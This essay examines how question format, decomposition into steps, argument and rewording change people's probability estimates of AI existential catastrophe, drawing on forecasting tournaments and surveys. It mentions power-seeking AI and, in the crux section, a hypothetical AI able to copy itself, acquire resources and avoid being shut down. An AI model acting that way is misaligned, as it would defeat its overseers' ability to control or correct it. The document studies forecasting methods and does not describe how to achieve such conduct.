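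With only two options, the judged probabilities always add up to 100 percent, since both calculations use the same two amounts of support. With three or more, separate judgements tend to add up to more than 100 percent, a pattern called subadditivity. For example, if three possible outcomes each have a support of 1, someone judging one of them compares it with "either of the others", a description that might have a support of only 1.5. She gives that outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40 percent. If she does the same for all three, the probabilities add up to 120 percent.

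In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked people for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 percent. A second group judged natural causes in three separate parts, giving 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 percent. More than 90 percent of American deaths were natural, so in this case the second group's total was closer to the truth.

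The effect was weaker when Tversky and Koehler asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. Few surveys about AI have tested for this effect. The scenario survey published in 2021 could not have detected it, because respondents divided a single total among the scenarios.

### What people miss when a branch is gone

An earlier experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), *Fault trees*, studied how people respond to a list that leaves things out. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that won't start. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems", and participants estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged to each.

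People who saw the full tree gave about 8 percent to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Going by the first group's answers, the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47 percent to cover the missing branches, but they gave it only about 14. People also judged a branch more important when it was split into two, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail to the whole tree made little difference.

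Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree left out nothing important. The last resembles how respondents read a list of answer options as information about what is normal.

Carlsmith's six premises are a single branch in this sense. They give a reviewer a detailed picture of one kind of disaster, but nothing in them prompts the reviewer to allow for other kinds. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, estimated a 30 percent chance of the disaster the premises describe and a 35 to 40 percent chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* makes the related point that a narrow definition of "misaligned AI"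 lowers the estimate by moving some of the risk into another category.

### Steps shrink the total and routes enlarge it

Splitting an estimate into parts can raise or lower it, depending on what the parts are. If a disaster needs every part to happen, the probabilities multiply. If any one part is enough and no two can happen together, the probabilities add.

| Number of parts | All required, 80% each | All required, 90% each | Any one enough, 2% each | Any one enough, 5% each |
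|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 6% | 15% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 24% | 60% |

The arithmetic is correct in every cell, and someone with coherent answers would get the same total however finely they divided the question. Carlsmith gave 40 percent to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems. Someone who split that premise into two equally likely steps should give each about 63 percent. If she felt unsure about both and wrote 50 percent for each, the premise would fall to 25 percent and the final estimate from 5.1 to 3.2 percent.

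Small errors in the parts grow in the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks each required step is 95 percent likely but writes 90, because 95 sounds overconfident. With six steps, her total drops from 74 to 53 percent, and with twelve it drops from 54 to 28 percent. If she instead adds up twelve mutually exclusive routes to disaster, and writes 3 percent for each when she thinks the chance is 2, her total rises from 24 to 36 percent.

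Another problem with adding the routes' probabilities is that it overstates the total when several routes can happen together. Twelve independent routes at 5 percent each give a 46 percent chance that at least one occurs, but adding them gives 60 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that people rarely add the probabilities explicitly. They tend to call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

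### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named the problem with long chains in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at an overall chance of 2 percent. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but the prediction-market estimate was 74 percent.

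Yudkowsky finds three errors in arguments of this kind:

- People use the chance of each stage as it looks today, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Even those who know this find it hard to change their minds enough about a world they are only imagining.
- They forget that there may be another way to the outcome. A wiki article on the same argument, *Multiple stage fallacy*, points out that Trump won so many delegates that the fight at the convention, Silver's last stage, never took place.
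- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 100, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look unlikely.

One surprising election is weak evidence that the method fails, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also grants that a low starting estimate might have been reasonable. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence, because by then everyone knew that Trump had passed four stages.

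Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between those two figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

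He also tried both lengths himself. With three steps he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. With six, choosing quickly, he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. His estimate fell by eight points when he used more steps, although he had written about this bias a few paragraphs earlier. He thought both estimates were too low.

### Carlsmith's checks and replies

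Carlsmith had raised most of these worries himself. He wrote that it may be difficult to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that reluctance to give very high probabilities could make the answer depend on the number of premises. He also wrote that the disaster could happen even if some premises were false, so his figure was a lower bound on the risk of this kind of disaster, though he thought the premises captured his main uncertainties.

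As a check, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises and gave them 65, 35 and 20 percent, for a product of 4.6 percent, which he rounded to 5. The shorter version should have the higher probability because the longer one adds conditions to it, but it came out half a point lower, a difference that rounding could easily cause. Carlsmith acknowledged another weakness in the check, which is that he had grown used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the two versions agree.

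Carlsmith also rewrote the argument as a list of ways things could go well, and got about a 95 percent chance of avoiding the disaster. Soares replied that this was not a check, because any one premise in the rewritten version is enough for safety. A person who gives each premise a middling probability will therefore tend to end up with a high probability of survival, for the same reason that she tends to end up with a low probability of disaster in the original.

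Soares thought Carlsmith should compare the argument with one in which survival requires several conditions to hold together. As an illustration, he listed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would put the chance of survival at 22.5 percent and of disaster at 77.5 percent. Soares did not present these as his own numbers.

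In his published replies to Soares, Carlsmith said that the result depends on whether survival really needs all three conditions. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive. The chain of steps to survival can also suffer from the bias that Soares found in the chain of steps to disaster. Soares has accepted elsewhere that the things that must go right are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others.

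Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. In that case it would be a mistake not to multiply the probabilities. If a hidden cause links the steps, he thought the argument should include it explicitly and give it a probability. In Silver's case, that meant estimating how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith was also considering raising the probability of his fifth premise, because a world where rogue AI had done a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely than he had allowed to end in full disempowerment.

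This part of the dispute is more about AI than about arithmetic. Soares thinks only a narrow range of systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so the fourth and fifth premises are nearly always true or false together. Carlsmith thinks a disaster that killed, say, 50 million people would provoke bans and international action before anything worse happened. A person's view on this should determine the probability they give the fifth premise, however many other premises there are.

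### Overall guesses have their own bias

The objection to estimating in steps is a reason to prefer a single overall guess only if such guesses are more accurate. Carlsmith warned that an argument with few or no premises can hide how many things have to go right.

Experiments with bets support him. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described a study in which most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 percent red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet has a 48 percent chance of winning and the second has 50. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, although that bet has a 52 percent chance. They overestimated the chance that several likely events would all happen, and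 underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would.

The differences in probability were tiny, so the study shows the direction of the bias better than its size. A single overall guess at the probability of AI catastrophe will tend to be too high if the catastrophe mainly needs a chain of likely steps, and too low if there are many unlikely routes to it.

Real events, unlike marble draws, are often not independent. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's argument may help to explain why people fail to multiply in problems of this kind. In ordinary life, someone who has got through several obstacles has usually shown skill, so she is more likely to get through the next one. People who reason this way about independent events will overestimate the combined probability.

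Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had criticized for his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, also defended the method. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities had been conditional and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps properly. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he judged that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Unlike those rates, however, the chance that a trillion-dollar accident leads to disempowerment cannot be measured.

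### When a person's steps and total disagree

The published reviews contain some direct evidence, because reviewers gave an overall probability as well as answers to the steps, and the two do not always match. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave six answers that multiply to 44 percent but an overall probability of 65 percent. One superforecaster's steps multiply to 0.4 percent, against an overall answer of 15 percent, and another's multiply to 0.007 percent, against 5 percent. Sometimes the overall answer was lower, as with a superforecaster whose steps multiply to 16 percent but who answered 12 percent. Most of the other reviewers gave overall probabilities that match the products of their steps, presumably because they had multiplied.

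The large gaps could mean that the steps pushed the estimates down, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The overall figures may also include disasters that the six premises leave out. But the two superforecasters' answers suggest that they may simply have forgotten to assume the earlier steps when judging the later ones. The one whose total was 5 percent gave 7, 5 and 6 percent to the last three premises. Those look like the chances of each event seen from today, since few people would give the last premise only 6 percent after granting that nearly everyone had been permanently disempowered. The one whose total was 15 percent gave 40, 15 and 10 percent. If both forgot the earlier steps, they made the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list, and their answers also lowered the group's medians for those premises.

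### What a fair test would compare

A reviewer can adjust her overall probability to match the product of her step probabilities, so a fair test would be a split-sample experiment. One group would give a single probability for the disaster Carlsmith describes, using his definitions. Other groups would get the three-step version, the six-step version, or a version in which survival requires several things at once. All groups would need the same background reading and about the same amount of time, since people who answer six questions may change their minds because they have thought for longer.

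Such a test would show that the format matters, but not which format is best. Finding the best one requires questions with known answers. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* describes a study of this type, which examined when conclusions assembled from separate judgements are closer to people's actual experience than conclusions reached directly. It found no reason to prefer splitting in every case, and warned that splitting a problem in a way that makes it less simple can give worse answers than an unaided guess.

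For AI risk, the nearest equivalent test would use events that need several steps and resolve within a year or two, such as a bill becoming law or a new drug reaching the market. Forecasters could estimate some directly and others in steps, and researchers could score both sets. The events would have to include rare ones, because the bias Soares describes grows as the true probability of each step approaches 100 percent or the number of steps increases. Even if one method scored clearly better, it might not be the better one for estimating extinction, because forecasters have never seen any of the later steps happen.

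## Whether estimates move when people argue and answer again

A group of superforecasters discussed Carlsmith's six premises for months, and their median overall estimate rose from 0.3 to 1 percent. The arguments may have caused the rise, but during those months some colleagues also joined the group and more news about AI came out. Three other studies asked people for the probability of an AI catastrophe, exposed them to arguments, and then repeated the question with the same wording and answer format.

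### Four months of incentives to persuade

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Ordinary tournaments reward accuracy, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had raised the concern a few months earlier that feedback about accuracy on existential risk comes too slowly to be much use. The organisers therefore rewarded explanations too. Their recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction.

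Participants gave their own forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both over four stages while working in teams. On the long-run questions, the organisers paid them for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. There were also prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 percent for the experts and 2.13 percent for the superforecasters.

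The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people seek to confirm their existing views when there is less risk of an embarrassing score. In support of the second explanation, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

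The second observation is weak support because most people guess that others think roughly as they do, so anyone far from the middle will predict the group badly, however good their reasoning. The finding that participants who predicted others best gave lower probabilities of disaster is weak support for the same reason. Most participants gave low probabilities, so those who shared that view could guess it more easily.

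Participants who commented on the results blamed the set-up more. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Their dozen team-mates were mostly identified by anonymous usernames. Another had never changed their mind much in a comment thread and kept wishing for a call. A third thought that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, thought the discussion had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks because it was spread over 59 questions.

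Participants may also have converged on a number before the first forecast. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent. If this list anchored people, it had already affected their first answers, so comparing stages would not reveal the effect. It can't have strongly anchored the superforecasters, who ended below 0.5 percent.

The stability of an estimate did not indicate its accuracy on the questions that have since resolved. Four of these questions concerned AI performance on tests, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. The superforecasters would have been more accurate on these four questions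 if they had moved toward the experts' estimates, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

### Who was left at the end

About 19 percent of the superforecasters and 51 percent of the experts dropped out. A group's median can change because members change their minds or because some of them leave, and with half the experts gone, the effect of departures could be large. Suppose ten experts give estimates of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10 and 20 percent, with a median of 2 percent. If the five least worried leave, the median rises to 5 percent, although nobody has changed an answer. Only comparing the same people at each stage avoids this problem.

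It is a guess that the less worried experts left more often. One commenter suggested that joining such a tournament was stranger for an academic than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including AI risk. Another pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of the superforecasters. These points don't affect how far individuals moved, but they make the 3 percent a poor estimate of what experts in general would say after four months of debate.

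The superforecasters also gave their probability of extinction from AI in a separate survey about how it would change if very capable AI arrived by 2070. Their median there was 0.225 percent, about 40 percent lower than the 0.38 percent median in the tournament. Both medians are tiny, and the same people may not have answered both times, but the difference didn't require anyone to be persuaded by an argument.

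### Separate causes and the total

The tournament asked about extinction from each cause and also about extinction from any cause. Superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 were 0.38 percent from AI, 0.074 percent from nuclear war and 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens. These add up to 0.464 percent, and natural causes such as asteroids would add very little. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent, more than twice that sum.

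Support theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people give the separately named parts of an event more total probability than the whole. But we can't tell from the medians whether any forecaster was incoherent. If one person gives 3 percent to AI, another gives 3 percent to nuclear war, a third gives 3 percent to a pathogen, and each gives nothing to the other two causes, the median for each cause is zero while the median total is 3 percent. The medians can also add up to more than the total. If each person gives 1 percent to two of the causes and leaves out a different one, the three medians add up to 3 percent, but every person's total is 2 percent.

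This effect is strongest when different people worry about different things. If people rank in the same order, from highest answer to lowest, on every cause, the medians add up exactly. The institute found that forecasts in the tournament were highly correlated across topics, so differences in what people worried about probably explain only part of the gap.

Some of the rest may come from causes that had no separate question, which a forecaster should still include in the total. Rounding could also contribute, since many superforecasters would have written 1 percent if they typically thought the total was around 0.6 or 0.7. Finding out how many forecasters contradicted themselves would require comparing each person's total with the sum of their answers on individual causes.

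The experts' figures are harder to compare because they come from different groups. The 3 percent for AI is the AI experts' median, the 0.55 percent for nuclear war is the nuclear experts' median, and the 6 percent for any cause is the median of all the experts.

### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

The institute's next study dealt with several of the participants' complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance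 above 10 percent.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. They read background material, argued on a forum, and met in pairs for about 35 moderated, hour-long video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. All of them estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

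| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Over eight weeks of argument, the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the arguments may not have caused all of that change. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The last cited a better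 understanding of how often other species have died out since humans appeared. At most three of the six could have lowered their estimates because of anything the sceptics told them.

Many participants made small changes that the medians don't show. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Excluding that correction, 15 of the 22 participants gave a different number at the end. The sceptics' changes nearly cancelled out, and while their median rose, their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had changed and 24 percent that nobody's had, while the rest found it complicated. These 22 forecasters changed their numbers more often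 than that, but few of them would have called such small changes a change of mind.

One sceptic's first answer, given before the debate began, was 3 percent, although everyone in the group had given less than 1 percent a few months earlier. The rise could be due to the new definition, which was wider because it included collapse, or to the release of GPT-4 in the meantime.

To test whether the two sides had simply misunderstood each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The summaries largely matched what the other group had written, but the sceptics' account of the case for worry left out one argument. A member of the concerned group had written that survival also requires many things to go right, which is the argument Soares made against Carlsmith. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez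 and Harris, 2024), Karger was asked why the groups had not converged. He doubted that more time would have helped, and saw no evidence that people who still disagreed after 50 to 100 hours would agree after 1,000.

### Why the evidence of 2030 may not help

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers proposed about 250, and everyone made quick forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to an expected 21.5.

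Much of a sceptic's expectation that her estimate will stay low follows from arithmetic, though it can sound like stubbornness. A coherent person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected new evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. A sceptic at 0.1 percent therefore can't believe there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will one day be at 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of being at 1 percent already contributes 0.1 percent to the average.

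On the METR question, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 percent chance by 2030, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. By the rule above, the absence of a finding should lower it only to about 0.09 percent. The sceptics therefore expect a result that should barely change their estimate.

Two people who agree on how likely a crux is can't expect its answer to close the gap between them at all. Rosenberg and colleagues give illustrative figures for an informative question, which I combine here into one case:

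- A concerned participant at 25 percent would fall to 6.2 if the answer were yes and rise to 29.7 if it were no.
- A sceptic at 1 percent would rise to 3.37 if it were yes and fall to 0.41 if it were no.

Both people think a yes is 20 percent likely. A yes would cut the gap between them from 24 points to under 3, but a no would widen it to more than 29, so the expected gap is still 24 points. A crux can be expected to bring such people closer together only if they disagree about how likely a yes is.

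The low figure of 1.2 points is therefore weak evidence that the participants would ignore surprising events. They did expect to be influenced by one another, as one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new information.

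### Changing the outcome did more than arguing

Some people could survive the outcome in the third row of the table. The sceptics' median for it was 1 percent, about eight times their final answer for existential catastrophe, whereas eight weeks of debate had raised that answer by only a fifth. The concerned group's median was 32 percent, compared with 20 percent for existential catastrophe. Both differences are in the expected direction, because killing most people is easier than killing everyone, as several sceptics had argued.

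The groups nearly agreed on the question about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at 90 percent, and the concerned group put it at 88 percent. But the sceptics' median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045, so much of their disagreement about 2100 is about how fast change will happen.

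The form of the question may partly explain that agreement. The thousand-year figure covers several outcomes that participants saw separately, including extinction that an AI intends, extinction by accident, extinction through misuse, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's reported well-being. According to support theory, people who judge each of these separately tend to reach a higher total than people who judge "a very bad outcome from AI" in one step. The sceptics, who were never asked the single question, were adding up outcomes they thought individually unlikely, so their 30 percent is the figure most open to this effect.

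### An hour in a lecture hall

In the third study, participants spent far less time and their estimates moved much more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after the event. About 180 people came, 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 people whose answers to the two surveys could be matched.

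The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares describe as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, using the middle of each range. The mean rose only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The mean is the better guide here because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median a long way, as with the researchers' jump from 5 to 10 percent.

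Of the 89 people, 54 (61 percent) chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time and 6 chose a lower one. How much their answers changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
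| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People rated their familiarity only after the event, and those who found the talk eye-opening might well have decided that they had known little beforehand. The results therefore don't establish that newcomers had the most to learn, though that is the obvious reading. Newcomers started from estimates similar to everyone else's, so they were not just catching up. The experts' decline comes from two people.

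Social pressure is another possible explanation for the change. The audience heard a speaker argue for a high number, then answered the same question again in the same room, knowing what he hoped they would think. The poll was anonymous, which reduces the pressure, but people who enjoyed the talk may still have wanted their answers to agree with it. There was no comparison audience that heard a talk on another subject or a case for optimism, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. People also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that beliefs really changed. The increase fits equally well with people feeling surer after spending an hour on a subject, whatever they learned.

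### What seven ranges can hide

The 61 percent who gave the same answer both times may still have changed their estimates. The five ranges between the lowest and the highest are 15 or 20 points wide, so a person who went from 41 to 59 percent counts as unchanged, while one who went from 59 to 61 counts as moving up by 20 points. If everyone in the hall had become exactly 6 points more worried, and their first answers were spread evenly across ranges 20 points wide, 30 percent would have moved into the next range and 70 percent would have chosen the same one again, which is close to what happened. The results would also look much the same if a third of the audience had moved by 20 points and hardly anyone else had moved.

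The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale, because "under 5%" is a single option. Someone whose estimate rose from one in a million to 4 percent, a 40,000-fold increase, would have ticked the same box both times. All eleven sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates between zero and 3 percent at the start and between zero and 2 percent at the end. With the Harvard answer options, all eleven would have counted as unchanged, although nine had revised their number. The share of people who "gave the same answer" therefore depends on how fine the answer options are, so figures from different studies can't be compared.

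### Repeating a question, arguing about it and rewording it

The tournament's forecasts were steady, but the studies don't support the inference that people hold real probabilities which a change of wording could not move far. An answer can be stable in three different ways. It is repeatable if the person gives it again when only the date has changed. It resists argument if she keeps it after hearing reasons to think otherwise, and it resists rewording if she keeps it when someone asks for the same probability in another way.

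None of the three studies included a group who answered twice with no debate in between, so we can't tell how much of the change in participants' estimates was random variation. The sceptics' small revisions, in both directions, look random to me, but confirming that would take such a group.

Someone's estimate can be very steady over time and under argument, yet change greatly with the wording of the question. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely but not impossible, and writes 1 when asked for a percentage. A month later she gives the same answer, either because she remembers it or because she turns the same opinion into the same number. In a tournament, her old forecast usually stands until she changes it. Then an opponent spends an hour arguing that advanced AI is difficult to control. She finds some of this convincing but still thinks extinction is very unlikely,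 so she leaves the 1 alone. If the form had asked her to complete "1 in __", she might have written 1 in 100,000 for the same opinion. The wording affects how she turns her opinion into a number, and she did that the same way every time she answered, while the argument could only change the opinion itself.

Writing down reasons may strengthen this effect. Participants in the tournament and in the collaboration defended their figures in front of colleagues, and someone who has published a page explaining why the risk is 0.1 percent has a motive to keep that figure. Such an explanation supports 0.1 percent over 10 percent, but it would usually support 0.01 percent equally well.

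In Slovic and Monahan's study of psychiatric patients, a different list of answer options changed the probabilities greatly but hardly changed the ranking. The disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group may be similarly stable. Both groups answered the same question in the same format, so wording can't explain why one group's answer was more than 150 times the other's. I expect the concerned group to remain more worried under any reasonable wording, but the levels, 0.12 and 20 percent, and the ratio between them could change.

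The tournament did not test the third property, because all participants gave percentages. The large effect of the "1 in X" format appeared only in the public follow-up. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less for the tournament's forecasters, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed that the effect would be smaller but replied that the format could still lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and experts' by a factor of ten thousand, both far smaller reductions than the public's.

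## The public survey in which 5 percent became 1 in 15 million

The public's probability estimates dropped in a side experiment to the tournament. Ezra Karger and his fellow organisers wanted to compare the forecasters with ordinary people. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them some of the tournament's questions. The graduates came largely from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results for the Forecasting Research Institute.

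Their median answers in percentages fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Luisa Rodriguez, in an interview she published with Harris, that he first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists, when he could have asked random people on the internet.

The organisers then asked the same graduates the question in another form. The graduates first read ten examples of chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave each risk a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

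| Median probability by 2100 | Experts, in percent | Superforecasters, in percent | Graduates, in percent | Graduates, "1 in X" after ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates also gave much lower chances of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

The drop from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, was for extinction from any cause. For extinction from AI alone, the answer fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Some later accounts pair the 5 percent with the 1 in 30 million, which mixes the two questions and makes the drop look twice as large as it was.

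Either drop would greatly change a cost-benefit calculation. Multiplying the chance of extinction by a world population of 8 billion gives 400 million expected deaths for the percentage answer and about 530 for the "1 in X" answer.

### What the two sets of answers have in common

The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both formats, at 40 percent when people answered in percentages and 50 percent in the "1 in X" format. The graduates seem to have lowered every figure while keeping roughly the same view of how AI compares with other dangers. Similarly, in Slovic and Monahan's study of psychiatric patients, giving clinicians and students a different list of options changed the probabilities but not the ranking.

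The levels can't be reconciled. The graduates had also given percentages for earlier dates, and their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. That is 300 times their later answer for 2100, which should have been at least as high. If the same people answered both times, some of them must have changed their minds between the surveys or expressed the same opinion in incompatible numbers, because the medians would have kept to the nesting rule if every respondent had.

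At least half the graduates answered 0.001 percent or less, so they were willing to use tiny numbers in the percentage format when an event seemed remote enough.

### Why the answers fell

The blank and the examples in the question changed at the same time, and no group saw only one of the changes. Respondents were also being asked for a second time. If the same researchers return with a list of very rare events, someone who first said 5 percent may reasonably conclude that they thought her answer was too high. Such a hint might account for part of the 750,000-fold drop, which ordinary drift between two surveys can't plausibly explain.

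Karger's explanation is that most people have no feel for small probabilities. He thinks that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000, because rare things seldom happen in an ordinary day, and that comparisons can help them. He gave the example of a New York Times journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. As Karger recalled it, she said she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at "maybe like 15%", which would sound alarming to many people who work on the subject.

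Karger also tried the comparisons on Rodriguez, asking her for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure, which he gave as around 1 in 50,000. Her first guess had been at least 20 times too low. She had reasoned from how lightning compares with stings, and her estimate rose, so a rare event on a list doesn't always pull answers down. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the technique helps on average.

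A less flattering explanation is that the graduates took the examples as a guide to which answers were acceptable. Karger's team tested this by going back again with a shorter list that left out the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest number on the list, so their answers depended on where the list ended. Karger thought these people might have a poor sense of small probabilities, or might only have been trying to say that they think the risk is very low. Either way, their answers should not be used in calculations as if they were estimates.

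Simple copying can't explain the original result. A median of 1 in 15 million means that at least half the graduates gave a probability below that of a newborn becoming president, the rarest event the organisers mentioned. If they had looked for a typical answer in the middle of the list, they would have said about 1 in 4,500, which is halfway between 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 million, counting in multiples. They more likely compared extinction with each example, decided it was less likely than all of them, and picked a number a little beyond the end of the list.

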